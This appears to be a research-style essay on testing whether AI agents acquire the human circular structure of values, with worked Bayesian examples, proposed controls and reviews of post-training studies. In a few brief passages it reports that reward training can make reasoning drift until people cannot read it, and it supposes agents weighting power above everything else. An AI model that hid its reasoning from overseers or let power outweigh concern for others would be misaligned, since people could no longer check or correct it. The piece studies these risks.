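Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that agents living among others tend to develop the human order. This figure and the others in the example are invented, except for the odds of a lucky match. After a match, the researcher should update like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a match if the idea is true / chance of a match if it is false)

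If the idea is false, the agents could still match because the designer accidentally built in the order. We assume the chance of this is 20% with weak controls and 2% with good ones. Otherwise, the chance of a match by luck is one in three with four goals and one in 60 with six. With six goals and good controls, the total chance of a false match is 0.02 + 0.98/60, or 3.6%.

Suppose that, if the idea is true, the chance of a match is 80% with four goals and 60% with six, since noise is more likely to put at least one goal out of place when there are six.

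| Study | Chance of a match if the idea is true | Chance of a match if it is false | Belief after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals, weak controls | 80% | 47% | 30% |
| Four goals, good controls | 80% | 35% | 37% |
| Six goals, weak controls | 60% | 21% | 41% |
| Six goals, good controls | 60% | 3.6% | 81% |

More goals and better controls each achieve little without the other. With only four goals, luck is still a good explanation for the result, even if the researchers are careful. Measuring more goals makes luck less likely, but if the controls are weak, the designer's choices could still easily have produced the result.

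Adding goals beyond six helps less. With nine, a lucky match is almost impossible, but the 2% risk of a built-in order remains, so a match would raise belief to only 88%, even if a real match were as easy to detect as with six. A second study would help more if another team wrote its own world and any mistakes it made were independent of the first team's. Two matches with six goals and good controls would raise belief to about 99%.

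### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

In the same example, a failure to match with six goals and good controls would lower belief from 20% to 9% if the study had a 60% chance of finding a real tendency. If that chance was 30%, belief should fall only to 15%.

That chance may be low for many reasons. The agents may be too simple to tell partners from strangers. The world may have no unexplored ground, or nobody worth helping. Or the researchers may have measured the wrong behaviours, such as speed when they meant to measure caution.

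Simple agents can at least have consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to reach a single object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some then learned to reach a second object. The researchers offered 108 of these agents pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that none had seen in training. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Nothing in the training required such consistency. However, preferences among shapes and colours are very different from a conflict between safety and generosity.

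A positive control, in which researchers create the pattern they are looking for, would make a null result more convincing. They could choose the reward weights of 250 agents so that six goals follow the human circle, then give the agents to colleagues who don't know the order. If the colleagues recover the order, the agents can learn six goals and the probes can measure them. The researchers should then weaken the pattern in steps until the analysis starts to miss it. This would show how strong a pattern the main study could have overlooked.

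Researchers also need to check that agents can pick up a circle from their surroundings. They could build a world whose payoffs should produce one, such as the world where a forager decides how far to travel and how much to share, and draw the reward weights independently. If no circle appears even there, its absence in other worlds would show little.

If these controls showed that the study would detect a real tendency 90% of the time, failing to detect one would lower belief that it exists from 20% to about 2.5%. But the controls can't show that the main world contained the conflicts people face, so the conclusion would apply only to worlds like the one tested.

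### From foragers to advanced AI

One objection is that we can learn little about advanced AI from small game-playing agents. The most capable general systems are first trained on human text, so we should not expect a foraging agent's choices to predict theirs. Even Silver and Sutton, who want AI to learn mainly from its own experience, concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that earlier agents trained in simulators never moved on to open-ended problems in the real world.

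The test concerns where the trade-off structure comes from, which affects whether we should expect it to last. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further in a stage called post-training, which increasingly uses rewards. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They are unsure how complete this explanation is. If it is right, an assistant's trade-offs come largely from the people and characters in its training text.

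The accounts differ on what should happen to the circle as training on rewards replaces training on text. If the human-specific account is right, only what the model learned from people would maintain the circle, so extended training on rewards could wear it away. If the social account is right, training among other agents with partly opposed interests should help to preserve it. If the general account is right, several competing rewards might be enough to preserve it. Training on a single reward, such as one for correct answers to maths problems, would lack that competition.

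### Whether reward training changes a language model's values

So far, the effect of post-training seems to depend on what it rewards. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked language models 550 questions on 11 topics at different points in post-training. Training on example answers changed the models' positions quickly. On immigration, one model's probability of taking a neutral position rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of this training. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changed little, because the answers in each pair tended to express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs whose values differed more, the models' positions shifted.

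Reward training can also leave existing preferences in place. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers typical of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in varying proportions. Further training on a roughly even mix of example answers could remove a model's preference for one party, however strong it was. When the training sequence included GRPO, a reward method, sometimes no mix could remove the preference.

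GRPO has a model produce several answers and trains it on the differences in their rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that the model learns little when most of the answers are the same. This could help values learned from text persist, because a model that almost never tries an alternative can't learn that the alternative earns more. The rewards in this study still came from human survey answers, so it doesn't show what happens without human data.

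Rewarding values directly can have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI included in a model's reward training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one given the same amount of reward training without those conversations. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved behaviour elsewhere. But people chose the traits, so these rewards are another way of teaching human values.

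Rewarding answers that a program can check comes closer to training without human judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured a model's tendency to lean towards breaking a rule when it had nothing to gain. This tendency measured 0.021 after training on example answers, 0.033 after preference training and 0.039 after training on checkable answers, so the last stage added very little. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a larger change in how models reason. When only the final answer earns a reward, the written reasoning can drift away from ordinary language, sometimes until people can't read it. This shows that reward training can loosen some habits learned from text, though it doesn't show a change in values.

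None of these studies tested whether the value circle persists through long training on rewards that involve no human ratings. Researchers could measure it at several points during such training. If it disappeared while the model could still understand the questions and choices, that would be evidence that it depended on text.

If the circle survived, the cause would be less clear, because earlier learning can persist. Brown and Young found that agents retrained to reach a second object still favoured features of the first, even when those features no longer brought any reward. A language model could keep the human circle for the same reason. Agents trained without human text avoid this problem.

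### General agents that learn mainly from experience

The question would become more urgent if developers built general agents that relied much less on human text. Silver and Sutton predict that agents will eventually learn far more from experience than from human data. They cite AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

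Both have since founded companies to pursue the idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. These plans are not evidence that the approach will produce a general agent.

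A small experiment suggests that human text may not be the only route to general skills. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two untrained networks. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict their output. With more computing power, the second network became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and DNA, without training on any of them. It only makes predictions, so it has no goals to trade off. But a network like this might one day give researchers a more capable starting point for agents trained without human data. They would have to choose its settings differently, because Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA to choose theirs.

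Learning from experience doesn't necessarily exclude human values either. Silver and Sutton suggest basing rewards on measurements such as heart rate or exam results, and using users' satisfaction to help determine which measurements count. An agent trained this way could learn human trade-offs from its users even without training on human text. To test where its trade-offs came from, researchers would need a version trained without that feedback.

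### Shared trade-offs and opposed priorities

Finding the human circle in advanced AI would not show that the AI wanted what people want, because two people with opposed priorities can fit the circle equally well, and so could two AI systems.

The method can't detect a priority that all the agents share. Suppose a population matches the human circle, and every agent then becomes willing to give up 10 more units of food for power. The average also rises by 10, so each agent is as far above or below it as before, and every correlation stays the same, whether or not the scores are centred. The agents would still match the human circle even if power mattered more to all of them than everything else combined.

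Reversing priorities has no effect on the correlations either. If every agent's score on each goal moved to the opposite side of that goal's average, by the same distance, two goals that used to rise together would still do so. Developers therefore have to measure priorities directly, for example by testing how much reward an agent will give up to avoid harming someone.

A shared structure could still help developers decide what to test. If an agent started to give more weight to power, they could use the human circle to predict a relative fall in its concern for others, and check for that before it caused harm. But if achievement and benevolence conflict in AI as they do in people, rewarding an agent only for success could unintentionally make it care relatively less about others.
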